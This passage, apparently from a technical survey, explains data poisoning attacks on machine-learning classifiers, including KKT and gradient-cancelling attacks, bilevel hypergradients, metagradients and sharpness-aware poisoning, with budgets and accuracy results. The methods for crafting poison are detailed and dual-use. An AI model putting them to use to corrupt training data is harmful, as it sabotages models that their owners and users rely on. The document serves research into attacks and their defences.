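In one experiment, an SVM predicts the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wants alcohol content to look like the only measurement that matters. Mei and Zhu got the target weights by relabelling the wines by alcohol content alone and training an SVM on the result. Their attack reached these weights with an effort of 370, on a scale based on the squared changes to the features. A simpler attack, which moved each wine just far enough to have no hinge loss under the target weights, needed 515. In another experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on Spambase to ignore the word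 "credit". The optimised attack needed an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from every email.

These target models are chosen for a particular behaviour and don't have to make many errors. The search for poisoning data still follows gradients, so it can get stuck, as attacks that optimise a loss can.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

When training ends at a minimum, the gradient of the training objective is zero. For a learner with a convex loss, the reverse also holds, so the attacker can check whether a set of poisoned examples $D_p$ leads to the target $\theta^*$ without training anything:

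$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; x, y) \;+\; 2\lambda\big(|D|+|D_p|\big)\,\theta^* = 0$$

Here $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the loss of the model $\theta$ on one example. The clean data pull the weights away from a bad target, and so does the penalty if the target's weights are large. The gradients of the poisoned examples have to cancel both pulls. Because $\theta^*$ is fixed, the clean gradient is constant, and the attacker needs to compute it only once.

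The spam filter with emails at $x = 2, 1, -1$ and $-2$ shows the drawback of this. Suppose the filter uses the logistic loss without a penalty. Any negative weight $w$ misclassifies all four emails, so every target in the table has an error rate of 100%. The third column gives the largest gradient that a single poisoned email can contribute at each target weight, whatever the email's score.

| Target weight | Clean gradient | Most from one poisoned email | Emails needed |
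|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −3.12 | 5.57 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −4.17 | 0.56 | 8 |
| −1 | −4.99 | 0.28 | 18 |
| −2 | −5.69 | 0.14 | 41 |

For a target of −1, the 18 emails from the previous section exactly cancel the clean gradient if each has a score of about −1.16 and the label "spam". For a target of −0.05, a single email with a score of −7.72 is enough. If the system rejects scores outside the range from −2 to 2, the target of −0.05 takes four emails.

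The budget therefore depends heavily on how confident the target model is in its wrong predictions, although the error count doesn't measure confidence. This is because a single poisoned email can contribute less when the target weight is larger, which follows from the limit on gradient inversion described in the previous section.

### Decoy parameters

In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang based an attack on this condition, as part of a study of defences that filter training data. They call the target *decoy parameters* and the method the KKT attack, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes how that attack gets its targets. The attacker takes training examples on which the clean model has a high loss, flips their labels, adds several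 copies of them to the clean data and trains a model. The attacker repeats this with different loss thresholds and numbers of copies to get many candidate targets.

Good decoy parameters make many errors on test data but have a low loss on the clean training data, whereas an attacker who maximises the clean loss looks for parameters where that loss is high. A target with a high clean loss is hard to reach because training on the clean data pushes the parameters strongly away from it. In the earlier example, model B has the most errors and the lowest average loss, so it looks like a promising decoy.

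The KKT attack finds the poison by minimising the length of the total gradient at the target. For a classifier with two classes, two distinct poisoned examples are enough in theory, one for each label, each repeated as often as necessary. The problem is then easy for an SVM, because an example with a margin below 1 has the hinge gradient $-yx$, which is linear in its features. The squared length of the sum is therefore a convex function, and a solver can find its minimum. With the logistic loss, the gradient is $-p\,yx$, where $p$, the probability of the wrong class, also depends on $x$. The problem is therefore not convex, and a search can stop at a poor solution.

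### Adding the point that separates two models best

Suya and colleagues build up the poison one example at a time:

1. Train the learner on the clean data and all the poison so far, which gives the current model $\theta_t$.
2. Find the acceptable example with the largest difference in loss, $\ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)$.
3. Add it to the poison and repeat.

The chosen example has a low loss under the target model and a high loss under the current one, so retraining tends to move the learner towards the target. The attack stops when the budget runs out, when the error rate is high enough, or when the largest difference in loss falls below a threshold. Suya and colleagues measure distance by this largest difference because, if it is close to zero in both directions, the two models have almost the same loss on every acceptable input.

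Suppose the spam filter uses the hinge loss with a very weak penalty on large weights, scores must lie between −2 and 2, and the attacker wants a weight of −0.5. In every round, an email labelled "spam" with a score of −2 has the largest difference in loss.

| Poisoned emails so far | Trained weight | Largest difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
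| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The second email changes nothing by itself, but without it the next two would not be enough.

The guarantee for this algorithm comes from online learning, the theory of learners that update after every example and compete with the best fixed model in hindsight. The target is one such fixed model. Let $L(\theta; D)$ be the total clean loss including the penalty, and let $\hat\theta$ be the model trained on clean data. After $T$ poisoned examples, at least one of the models trained along the way is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, where

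$$\epsilon \le \frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta^*; D) - L(\hat\theta; D)}{\gamma\, T}$$

The constant $\gamma$ depends on the target and the learning task. The term $\alpha(T)$ grows only as fast as $\log T$, so the distance shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds poison. It shrinks sooner if the target has a low clean loss, which supports preferring such decoys.

The guarantee requires a convex loss with a bounded slope and a strongly convex penalty, such as a squared penalty. The target model must also be attainable, meaning that some training set would produce it.

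### A minimum number of poisoned points

Suya and colleagues also prove how many poisoned examples any attack needs to reach a given target. Let $\theta$ be any other model with a lower clean loss. For the learner to prefer the target, the poison has to make up the difference, and each poisoned example can favour the target by no more than the largest difference in loss. Leaving out the terms for the penalty, the bound is

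$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta^*; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)\big]}$$

In the last example, the total clean hinge loss is 7 at the target and 4 at $w = 0$. Each email the attacker adds can reduce this gap of 3 by at most 1, so the attacker needs at least three emails. With exactly three, all weights between −0.5 and 0.5 have the same hinge loss, so the weak penalty makes the learner choose $w = 0$. Including the penalty raises the bound slightly above three, so four emails are optimal.

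The bound holds for every choice of $\theta$, and the algorithm produces a new candidate in each round, so the attacker can compute the bound for each candidate and keep the highest. Suya and colleagues did this for linear SVMs, using the model their attack had produced as the target. In an attack on one subgroup of people in a census data set, they used 1,866 poisoned examples, and the bound was 1,667. The gap was wider for indiscriminate attacks. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, they used 5,458 examples to get an error rate of about 10%, and the bound was 3,850. On photographs of dogs and fish, the bound was about half the number they used.

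### Hinge and logistic learners

For an SVM, the difference between two hinge losses consists of linear pieces, so a solver can find the best example on each piece and then the best overall. The difference between two logistic losses isn't piecewise linear, so Suya and colleagues search for its maximum by taking gradient steps from several random starting points, and may miss it. A similar guarantee still holds if the difference they find is always at least a fixed fraction of the true maximum, but they can't check that it is. They report no lower bounds for logistic regression, because underestimating the maximum would make the bound too high.

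The approximate search worked well in practice, while the KKT attack mostly failed on logistic regression. The table compares test accuracy after each attack, using the same target and the same number of poisoned examples. Without poison, all the models are 98.5 to 99.1% accurate.

| Learner and data | Target error | Poison, share of clean data | KKT attack | Suya et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 10% | 42% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
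| SVM, digits | 15% | 48% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM, dogs and fish | 30% | 9% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression, digits | 10% | 16% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Logistic regression, digits | 15% | 30% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 10% | 99.5% | 72.5% |

In the last row, the KKT attack left the model slightly more accurate than it was without poison. Suya and colleagues attribute this to the non-convex objective. They add that the KKT attack aims to reach the target exactly, which may be impossible with the number of examples it has, whereas their own attack only has to get closer. This can affect SVMs as well. For the SVM with a 15% target error, the KKT attack with four fifths of the poison in the table left the model 98.3% accurate, almost as accurate as the clean model.

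The budgets on the digits are very large, up to nearly half the size of the clean training set. Smaller budgets better show whether aiming at a target does more damage than maximising a loss. Suya and colleagues compared the two approaches on the digits, using a target model with a 15% error rate. The min-max attack in the table and both gradient attacks aim to raise a loss.

| Attack and learner | 5% poison | 15% poison | 30% poison |
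|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max attack, SVM | 97.0% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Gradient attack, SVM | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Chosen target, SVM | 96.2% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| Gradient attack, logistic regression | 98.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Chosen target, logistic regression | 96.5% | 89.1% | 83.1% |

The attack aimed at a chosen model does best in every test, but at 5% poison it leads the min-max attack by only 0.8 percentage points. The gradient attacks were also at a disadvantage because they were so slow that Suya and colleagues used each poisoned example 10 or 100 times instead of computing new ones. A check on logistic regression suggested, however, that using 10 copies made little difference. In the 2023 comparison by Suya, Zhang and colleagues, leading attacks mostly did about equally well on the same data with 3% poison. Aiming at a chosen model may therefore help mainly when the attacker can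 add a lot of poison.

### Gradient cancelling on neural networks

The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their training loss isn't convex. Suya and colleagues tried their attack on a small network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, aiming to make it misclassify the 1s. To remove randomness, they used the same starting weights in every round and trained on all the data at once. The difference in loss fell quickly, but accuracy on the 1s dropped by less than 2 percentage points even when the poison amounted to 55% of the clean data. They could not explain this. After further changes the attack worked on this network, but on convolutional networks its effect on accuracy remained erratic even though the loss converged smoothly.

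Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, return to the gradient condition. Their attack, *gradient cancelling*, applies it to any differentiable model. With $g$ as the average gradient on the clean data at the target, $g_p$ as the average gradient on the poison and $\varepsilon$ as the budget, the attacker minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert g + \varepsilon\, g_p \big\rVert^2$$

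The attacker starts from a random sample of clean images, keeps their labels, and changes the pixels by gradient descent. The target model's weights stay fixed during the search, so each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The attacker never retrains a model, whereas Suya and colleagues' algorithm retrains one for every new example.

For a neural network, a zero gradient at the target is necessary but not sufficient for training to end there. Training would stay at the target if it started there, but training from random weights may end somewhere else. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the damage after retraining from scratch.

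The attacker gets candidate targets from gradient-based parameter corruption, which directly overwrites the weights of a trained model. The attacker limits the size of the change relative to the weights, and a larger limit allows a worse model. The attacker prepares targets with different limits, discards those that the budget provably can't reach, runs gradient cancelling on the rest, and keeps those for which the objective falls below a tenth of its starting value. From these, the attacker picks the target with the lowest accuracy on a validation set. The final choice therefore depends on actual errors, although gradients of a differentiable objective produced the candidates.

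The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The second column gives the drop for the target model. Budgets are relative to the clean data, so 100% means as many poisoned images as clean ones. The last column gives the drop for an attack that the same group published in 2022, which maximises the loss on held-out data. ResNets are widely used deep image classifiers.

| Model and data | Target itself | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | 2022 attack, 3% |
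|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

At 3% poison, gradient cancelling did two to nine times as much damage as the 2022 attack. It also did much more damage than gradient matching, which only aligns the direction of the poison's gradient with that of a reversed loss. The results were almost the same when the attacker replaced 3% of the clean images instead of adding to them.

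But the poisoned images behind these figures can have pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the damage to logistic regression fell from 23 to 11 points at 3% poison and from 64 to 27 at 10%. The damage to the convolutional network at 3% fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points. A system that checks that its inputs are in range would be exposed only to the weaker attack. They report clipped results only for MNIST, so it is unclear how much of the damage to the ResNets would remain.

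### Targets out of reach

For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues derive the smallest budget with which any attack can reach a target $w$:

$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{\langle w, g\rangle}{0.278},\; 0\right)$$

The attacker can compute this threshold from one inner product, without any training. The numerator is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the weights grow in proportion. If it is positive, the clean data push the weights back towards zero, and the poison has to counteract this. The constant 0.278 is the most that one poisoned example can contribute along $w$. For the spam filter with a target of −1, the average clean gradient is −1.25, so $\tau$ is 4.48. With four clean emails, the attacker needs at least 17.9 poisoned ones, which matches the 18 found above.

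If the numerator is negative, any budget is enough in principle, because the clean data themselves push the weights outwards. But a very small budget then requires poisoned examples with very large features.

The constant depends on the learner's loss. For the hinge loss it is 1, because an example keeps its full gradient until its margin reaches 1. Steering an SVM spam filter to a weight of −1 therefore takes seven emails. Six would balance the clean gradient, and a seventh overcomes a weak penalty. For squared-error regression, one example can contribute without limit, and an attacker with unrestricted features can reach any target with any budget.

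With more than two classes, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the constant is larger. For ten classes the constant is about 1.10, so the proven threshold is roughly a quarter of what the two-class formula gives. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class value for ten classes because they find it a better guide to where the attack succeeds. The two-class value ranges from 0.98 to 2.48 for the targets in the table above.

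One of the paper's experiments shows why treating the threshold as a hard limit would be a mistake. The experiment used gradient cancelling to target models that the 2022 attack had produced with 100% poison. For the logistic regression model, the two-class formula gives a threshold of 2.33, but the 2022 attack had apparently produced that model with a budget of 1. The proven threshold for ten classes is about 0.6, which is consistent with the attack succeeding at that budget.

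Even by the stricter standard, a budget of 3% can't reach any of the five targets in the table, but the attack still lowered accuracy by 6 to 23 points. The poison cancels part of the clean gradient and moves the model part of the way to the target, and a model partway to a very inaccurate target can be inaccurate too.

Aiming at a chosen model can waste much of the poison budget, though. Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their logistic regression target, which leaves all its predictions unchanged but lowers the two-class threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. At 3% poison, the damage rose from 23 to 44 points. At 100% poison, it rose from 67 to 80 points, more than the 71 points the target itself loses, so the learner evidently didn't end up at the target, although the budget exceeded the threshold. For the convolutional network, halving the weights raised the damage at 3% poison from 9.6 to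 12 points.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) extends gradient cancelling to systems that train a small classifier on top of a pre-trained network. The attacker can first choose poisoned features and then look for images that produce them. The thesis reports that such systems are much more vulnerable when the new task uses images very different from those in pre-training.

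### The choice of target

The lower bound of Suya and colleagues and the threshold of Lu and colleagues each apply to a single target model. Neither limits how many errors an attacker can cause with a given number of poisoned points, because another model that makes just as many errors may take far fewer points to reach.

Suya and colleagues found such models by improving how they generate targets. They repeatedly updated the model used to choose high-loss examples for label flipping, instead of always using the clean model. For SVMs on the digits 1 and 7, the new targets made about as many errors as the old ones but had a lower total loss on the clean data.

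| Target error | Clean loss, old target | Clean loss, new target | Poison, old target | Poison, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

To cause an error rate of about 10%, the attack on the new target needed 2,432 poisoned examples. The model produced by the attack on the old target provably requires at least 3,850. Anyone who took 3,850 as the minimum needed for a 10% error rate would have overestimated the number by more than half.

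A target model that needs few poisoned examples can be a poor choice because a small change in the clean data can make the attack fail. One poisoned email at −7.72 gives the spam filter a weight of −0.05, which misclassifies everything. But if the clean data contain one more spam email at $x = 2$, the trained weight becomes positive and the filter classifies all the clean mail correctly. The 18 poisoned emails chosen to produce a weight of −1 would still make it misclassify the clean mail. An attacker who doesn't know the clean data exactly, or can't reach the target exactly, needs a target that misclassifies the clean data by a larger margin, which takes more poisoned examples. This may be why Suya and colleagues found that aiming for a higher error rate than they wanted often took fewer poisoned examples.

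How an attacker generates a target model also affects whether it is attainable. If the target comes from training on data with flipped labels, that data already produces it, and the attack only has to do so with fewer examples. One label-flipping attack needed 6,510 examples to raise the SVM's error to 5%, and Suya and colleagues came close to the same model with 1,737. Overwriting the weights directly can give a much worse model, but training may not be able to produce it.

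An attacker doesn't need one exact model. In another of Mei and Zhu's experiments, the attacker wants to hide the warming trend in a century of records of how long a lake stays frozen each year. The attacker requires only that the fitted line's slope not be negative, and leaves the other parameter free. Lu and colleagues also note that poisoning succeeds if the attacker can reach any model in a set of sufficiently bad ones, but concede that searching a large set may not be feasible. Finding the reachable model with the most errors would mean solving the bilevel problem again with the error count as its objective. Suya and colleagues leave a systematic search for good targets to future work, and both groups choose theirs by trial and error.

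## Maximising held-out loss through the training of a neural network

An attacker who wants to raise the loss on held-out data has to differentiate through the learner's training, unlike one who aims at a chosen model. The attacker does this to compute the *hypergradient*, the derivative of the trained model's performance with respect to the training data. For a neural network, the hypergradient takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. If such an attack barely harms a network, the held-out loss may be a poor objective, or the attacker may have followed an inaccurate gradient.

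### The attacker-learner game of 2022

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker, as leader, moves first and the learner, as follower, responds. The learner minimises $L_{\text{train}}$, the cross-entropy loss on the clean and poisoned training data together, and the attacker maximises $L_{\text{val}}$, the cross-entropy loss on a clean validation set.

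The *total gradient* combines the general formula for the learner's response with the gradient of the validation loss:

$$\nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{val}} = -\big(\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

The inverse Hessian corrects for curvature, because the same push moves the trained parameters much further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves sharply. Lu and his co-authors avoid inverting the Hessian by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the product of the inverse and a vector from a series of Hessian-vector products. Each of these takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

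*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that training a deep network to its minimum for every hypergradient can be intractable. In the 2022 attack, the attacker and learner instead alternate, with the attacker taking one step and then the learner taking 20. The attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones with the same labels, rather than adjusting the images directly, so thousands of poisoned images can change at once.

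The table shows the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% poison. The earlier attack is back-gradient optimisation on MNIST and MetaPoison on CIFAR-10. MetaPoison, originally a targeted attack, differentiates through only two training steps.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack | Hours | Total gradient | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.5 | 27 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
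| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.4 | 239 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 0.1 | 2,153 | 1.1 | 75 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 1.1 | 35 | 4.3 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 2.1 | 108 | 5.5 | 162 |

That was the state of the art in 2022, and Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally harder to poison than simpler models. But in their tests, the damage depended heavily on how the attacker searched for poisoned data. They normally train the image-generating network to reproduce its inputs before an attack. Without this step, the damage to logistic regression fell from 2.8 points to 0.3, and the damage to the convolutional network on MNIST fell from 1.1 to 0.4, although the attacker maximised the same loss. Taking twenty attacker steps for every learner step raised the damage to the three-layer network from 1.5 to 1.7 points,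 but took ten times the computation of the usual schedule. The full attack on ResNet-18 took too much computation, so they split the data into eight parts and ran the attack separately on each.

### What a truncated gradient leaves out

Differentiating through a few training steps and inverting the Hessian are closely related. Near a minimum, with a small enough step size $\eta$, the inverse of the Hessian $H$ is the sum of a series:

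$$H^{-1} = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^k$$

Differentiating through $K$ steps keeps the first $K$ terms, which recover a fraction $1 - (1-\eta h)^K$ of the true response in a direction with curvature $h$. Two steps recover 75% of the response when $\eta h = 0.5$, but only 2% when $\eta h = 0.01$. In the latter case, 20 steps recover 18% and 200 steps recover 87%. Differentiating through only a few steps therefore misses most of the response in low-curvature directions, where the poison could move the parameters furthest.

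*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the full matrix has 10 billion entries, while the two small ones have about a million in total. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of their product, so the attacker also gets an estimate for the flat directions, but the approximation ignores all interaction between layers.

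The study first checks the inverse on linear regression, where the exact answer is available. With 500 parameters, the relative error was 0.8% for KFAC, 7.8% for ten iterations of conjugate gradient and 49% for ignoring curvature. This test favours KFAC, whose approximation is exact for linear regression apart from sampling noise. With 10 parameters, conjugate gradient was more accurate.

Liao, Dangel and Yu added KFAC to the 2022 attack. The attacker still maximises validation cross-entropy with 3% poison.

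| Model and data | Drop with the Hessian | Drop with KFAC | Hours, Hessian | Hours, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

The damage grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7 with the attacker's loss unchanged. This is good evidence that the earlier search had missed more damaging poison, but weaker evidence that a more accurate gradient was the reason. Nobody measured how accurate either hypergradient was during these attacks. KFAC also adds a small constant to the curvature to stabilise the inverse, which might help by itself. The 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 are fewer than the 4.3 that the 2022 paper reported for a network with the same description, so differences between two implementations can matter as much as the curvature estimate.

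### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoid the inverse Hessian by using the same backward recursion as back-gradient optimisation, written for any optimiser. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and any memory the optimiser keeps, and let $z$ stand for the poisoned examples. Each training step computes $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$. With $A$ as the attack objective, the attacker starts at the end of training and works backwards:

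$$a_T = \frac{\partial A}{\partial s_T}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \nabla_z A = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}$$

Engstrom and his co-authors call the result a *metagradient*, another name for the hypergradient. It is exact for that training run, apart from rounding.

Back-gradient optimisation recovers earlier training states by running training backwards, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent isn't exactly reversible, and rounding errors build up. Engstrom and his co-authors introduced a method that instead reruns stretches of training forwards, with every random choice fixed so that the states are exactly the same each time. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment with more closely spaced saves, and repeats this on the last part of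 that segment until it has a few consecutive states to differentiate through. It then deletes those states and moves back to the stretch before them.

For $T$ steps, this requires storing roughly $k \log_k T$ states and repeating the training about $\log_k T$ times. Twelve passes over 40,000 images in batches of 250 make 1,920 steps, so with $k = 12$ the attacker would store about 36 states and repeat the training about three times. Computing the derivative adds computation too, because differentiating a training step means differentiating a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

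### Why training has to be smooth

Exact metagradients of standard training were often infinite, and Engstrom and colleagues found them generally unhelpful for optimisation. These derivatives describe only the effect of tiny changes to the data, and a slightly larger change can have a completely different effect.

The problem can also arise in the spam filter. Suppose the filter uses the hinge loss without a penalty, starts at $w = 0$ and trains for two steps of size 0.5. The attacker adds one email labelled "spam" to the four clean ones and adjusts the new email's score.

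| Score of the poisoned email | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Clean hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | 0.503 | 0.606 | 0.197 |
| −0.99 | 0.501 | 0.602 | 0.199 |
| −1.01 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| −1.03 | 0.497 | 0.994 | 0.003 |

In every row, the exact derivative of the clean loss with respect to the score is −0.1, which suggests that the attacker should lower the score to raise the loss. But lowering it from −0.99 to −1.01 removes nearly all the damage, a jump that the derivative does not capture. The first step now ends just below 0.5, where the clean emails at 2 and −2 still have margins below 1, so they push the weight up again in the second step.

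To find training procedures without such jumps, Engstrom and his co-authors measure *metasmoothness*. They choose a random direction $v$ in which to change the training data and a small distance $h$. They then train three times, with the data changed by 0, $hv$ and $2hv$, and compare the resulting parameters $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$:

$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{|\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{0,j}|}{\lVert\theta_{2h}-\theta_0\rVert_1}\; \operatorname{sign}(\theta_{h,j}-\theta_{0,j})\; \operatorname{sign}(\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{h,j})$$

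The result is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if every parameter reverses direction. For the spam filter, scores of −0.99, −1.01 and −1.03 give −1, while three scores on one side of the jump give 1.

They used this measure to choose among variants of a small image classifier, ResNet-9. Widening the layers and scaling down the network's final output made training smoother, as did moving batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network) before each layer's nonlinear function. Their smooth version also replaces max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The measure also strongly predicted how far an attacker could raise the validation loss with metagradient steps.

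### From 92.4% to 78% on CIFAR-10

For the attack, Engstrom and his co-authors split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm and may replace 1,000 training images (2.5%), but can't choose which ones. The attacker must keep pixel values in the valid range but may also change the labels, even to a mixture of classes.

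The attacker maximises the average validation loss, as in 2022. At each step, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on freshly shuffled data, computes the metagradient for a batch of validation images, and moves every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction of its metagradient's sign. Any value that leaves the permitted range is reset to the nearest limit. Because the starting weights and data order change each time, the poison can't depend on one particular run.

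Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, so the error rate nearly tripled. The drop of 14.4 percentage points was almost six times the poisoning budget. The poisoned network did worse than a single-layer network trained on the clean data, which reaches 83%.

Gradient cancelling, the strongest earlier attack according to Engstrom and his co-authors, lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point. They describe their improvement as an order of magnitude, but that depends on restricting pixels to the valid range. Without this restriction, gradient cancelling had lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 13.7 points at 3% poison, about as much as metagradients achieved on the smaller network with it. The new comparison therefore suggests that most of the earlier damage to image networks came from pixel values that no real image has. It doesn't include the 2022 attack on held-out loss. The closest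 published figure for that attack is a drop of 5.5 points on ResNet-18, which is a different network, using poison with unchanged labels.

A real attacker can't make the victim use the smooth network, so Engstrom et al. also trained a standard version on the same poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over. The attacker needs the smooth network only to compute the gradient, much as the attacker of an SVM can smooth the hinge loss while the victim keeps the ordinary one.

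### Poison that survives retraining

Retraining on the same poisoned data can lead to a different network, and the damage may then disappear. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, deal with this by changing the objective. Their attacker looks for the nearby model on which the poison works worst and tries to make even that model bad:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \min_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho}\; A(\hat\theta + v)$$

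The vector $v$ is a small change to the trained parameters, and $\rho$ limits its size. Solving the inner problem exactly would take a lot of computation, so He et al. take a single step of length $\rho$ against the gradient of $A$ and compute the attack gradient there.

In the earlier spam-filter example, a weight of −1 is a better target under this objective than −0.05, because changing the weight by 0.1 is enough to undo all the errors at −0.05.

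He and his co-authors tested the idea mainly on targeted and backdoor attacks that alter 1% of the training images. They added it to two existing attacks based on gradient matching. The table gives the success rate against a ResNet-18 retrained from scratch. Limits on pixel changes are on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack and largest pixel change | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, sharpness-aware |
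|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Targeted, 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% | 62.1% | 86.8% |
| Targeted, 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 31.6% |
| Backdoor, 8 | 31.5% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 41.8% |

The advantage also held when the victim used another network design. On VGG11, for example, the targeted attack's success rate rose from 42.9% to 47.6%. But both versions did much worse on VGG11 than on ResNet-18, so searching near one trained network only partly makes up for not knowing which network the victim will use.

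The method also strengthened attacks on overall accuracy, though only at much larger poisoning budgets. With half of all CIFAR-10 training images altered, ResNet-18 reached 93.4% accuracy under the original attack and 90.0% under the sharpness-aware one, compared with 94.8% on clean data. With every image altered, accuracy fell to 21.2% and 10.9%, respectively. The original attack in these tests lowers the training loss instead of raising held-out loss, so the results provide little evidence about how well the held-out objective works with a small share of poison.

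For the targeted and backdoor attacks, however, He and colleagues kept the gradient-matching method and the cross-entropy loss, and changed only the models on which the attacker measures success. So the choice of objective can matter even when the optimiser stays the same.

### Is the objective or the gradient to blame?

The most telling result is that 1,000 images, found by maximising an ordinary loss on a smoother stand-in, lowered the standard network's accuracy by 10 points. Metagradients of standard training are often infinite, so an attacker who followed them would probably have done little damage, and might have mistakenly concluded that the network was robust or that cross-entropy was the wrong loss to maximise.

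Weak results from earlier attacks on neural networks therefore don't show by themselves that held-out loss is a bad attack objective. The strong result doesn't show that it is a good one, because another loss might have caused more errors with the same 1,000 images. We also can't attribute the whole improvement since 2022 to the gradient, because the 2025 attacker could also change labels and attacked a different network.

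Reporting the held-out loss that an attack reaches would help distinguish the explanations. If the loss hardly rises, the search has failed or the learner is robust. If it rises steeply but errors don't rise with it, as with the larger budgets on Spambase, the problem is the objective. The comparisons of 2022 and 2026 rank attacks by the drop in accuracy, which doesn't distinguish these two cases.

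In one test in the 2022 paper, Lu and his co-authors had the attacker maximise the learner's own training loss, measured on clean and poisoned data together, instead of the validation loss. The damage to logistic regression fell from 2.8 points to almost nothing, and the convolutional network on MNIST became 0.4 points more accurate. The test keeps cross-entropy but changes both the data on which the attacker measures it and the gradient, so it is not a direct comparison of objectives. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero, so the second-order term drops out and the attacker only raises the loss on the poisoned images themselves. The figures for both neural networks are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the older min-max attack, so they may not come from the same algorithm as the figures beside them.

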